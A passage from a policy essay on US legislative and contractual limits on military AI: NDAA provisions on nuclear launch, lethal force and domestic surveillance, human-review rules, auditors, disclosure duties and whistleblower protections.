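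Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee human operators a minimum time to think. In April Axios described the group's "five-second rule", which is meant to stop operators from approving whatever an AI system recommends. A short minimum is better than none, but the rule would not ensure that reviewers have the information to disagree, and it would have permitted the best-known case of this problem. Laperruque recalls that Israeli personnel spent less than a minute on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, and that they described their role as "a stamp of approval".

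### The defence authorisation bill

Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other senator had joined Gillibrand's bill and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that act every year, so it is the most likely way for any of these limits to become law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The AI provisions mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the main text. Slotkin took this as a sign that the parties agreed. She told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that the text "wouldn't have made it in there if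 it were a controversial thing".

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes three limits in the committee's text:

- The Pentagon could not use AI to launch nuclear weapons.
- It could not use AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".
- It could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

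The Arms Control Association notes that the surveillance protections are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. On weapons, commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces the phrase to Senator Mark Kelly. This wording probably wouldn't prevent armed drones from choosing their own targets, because an officer who sent them into a marked zone could accept responsibility for whatever they attacked.

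The committee's practical requirements may achieve more. Operators would have to have a way to intervene, and the Pentagon would have to record how a system selected targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work under realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

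The House bill leaves much more to the Pentagon. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the bill gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and lists what the new policy must include, such as procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. *The NDAA* also notes that the Senate text doesn't directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its weapons reviews, so it is unclear whether that power would survive.

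The Senate version then stalled. A vote to take up the bill on 14 July got 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate still had only the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, is apparently the version the two chambers negotiated. The committee's wording is only a proposal unless the final act adopts it.

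### Whether the limits belong in statute

The Pentagon's best objection to Anthropic, that nobody elected its executives, doesn't apply to Congress. Slotkin told Pentagon nominees at a hearing that there was "really no law" on military AI and that both parties in Congress were at fault, according to a report carried by Newswav. Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for public rules, and notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, in private and without congressional oversight.

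The Pentagon answers that it already complies. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The legal claim is hard to check because, Laperruque writes, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that buying Americans' data satisfies the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on the practice. If the Pentagon's lawyers don't count analyzing bought data as mass surveillance, Parnell's statement could be sincere and the city ranking could still go ahead.

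A stronger objection is that statutes are slow and go out of date. Congress might ban a design that later turns out to be safer than the alternatives. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that weapons rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to reconsider them. This would keep the rules current, but if Congress couldn't agree on a renewal, they would lapse with nothing to replace them.

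A weapons ban would also bind American forces and not their enemies. This matters most when the enemy can jam communications. Schiff's bill would forbid an unmanned weapon from choosing new targets after it lost contact, which would rule out the feature that makes autonomy attractive. I think this is a serious argument for exceptions and waivers in the weapons rules. It doesn't apply to domestic surveillance, where there is no enemy to match, so Congress could pass the surveillance limits without settling the harder question of weapons.

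A statute like Slotkin's might have prevented much of the dispute with Anthropic. Amodei's main worry in the last days of the dispute was the analysis of data bought in bulk. If the law had already forbidden this analysis, he could have accepted "all lawful uses" on that point. The word "appropriate" would still have been an obstacle on weapons. If Anthropic had still refused to sign, neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's would have stopped Hegseth from designating the company a supply-chain risk.

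### Stronger contract terms

Developers could ask for better terms without waiting for Congress, starting with clearer definitions. Laperruque wants OpenAI to say whether its ban on "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" covers sorting data the military already holds, for example to make threat assessments when troops deploy to American cities. OpenAI could answer by copying Gillibrand's list of forbidden purposes into its contract. Getting the Pentagon to agree would probably be harder than drafting the terms, since it reportedly asked Anthropic to delete a specific phrase about bulk data.

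The working group of developers and officials announced in March 2026 would be a natural place to agree on standard definitions. If every supplier used them, the Pentagon couldn't get looser wording by switching to a competitor. But the definitions wouldn't bind anyone until they appeared in a contract.

The neutral auditor that Turner proposed to Google would help with secrecy, because an auditor with a security clearance could read logs on a network that Google can't reach. Amodei couldn't establish whether the military had used Claude for the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, but such an auditor could have. An audit after the strike wouldn't have prevented it, but might have changed how the military used the model afterwards.

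By contrast, the reporting clause in Gillibrand's bill would require developers to tell the Pentagon about stolen model weights, tampering or dangerous model behaviour, in some cases within 72 hours. It wouldn't require the Pentagon to tell a developer if a military unit misused its model.

A right to suspend one use would be less drastic than ending the whole contract. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled particular services but left Israel's cybersecurity services running. The Pentagon is unlikely to give a supplier that power, because Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to make sure no company can cut them off. As a compromise, the Pentagon itself could pause a disputed use while a cleared arbitrator decided whether the contract allowed it, with an exception for operations already under way. Other transaction agreements leave the parties free to write such a procedure. A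 short pause would do little harm to a project like the city ranking, which would take months anyway. The Pentagon might still refuse, because the arbitrator would have the final say, which the Pentagon denied to Anthropic.

### Disclosure

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, told Axios he wants more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Publishing the contracts' surveillance and weapons clauses would reveal little about military operations and would settle many of the arguments about what OpenAI and Google agreed to. It would also make it harder for a company to advertise a limit as a red line when its contract states only a preference.

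Congress already requires some reports about weapons. Basumallik and colleagues list three duties from recent defence acts:

- The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
- It must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- It must notify Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive, and explain why.

Under these duties, a few committees would learn that the directive had been loosened, but only after the change. The reports could also become less informative, because a weapon that complied with the looser version wouldn't need a waiver. The duties don't cover domestic surveillance, so the unit ranking a city's residents wouldn't have to report anything under them.

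Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract. Such a check might have delayed Grok, which several government offices had doubts about. Last year's defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, but Grok was already in use within Maven by June 2026.

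Reports and assessments depend on the Pentagon's own account, so Schiff's bill also tries to protect people who would contradict that account. It would require that anyone who develops or uses military AI have a confidential way to raise concerns with oversight officials. An OpenAI engineer who recognised a forbidden project could then report it without going to the press or putting classified details into a company system. But the bill says that confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". This exception may refer to misconduct by the person making the report. If it refers to the misconduct being reported, the engineer would lose confidentiality when reporting serious or illegal conduct, which is when it is most needed.
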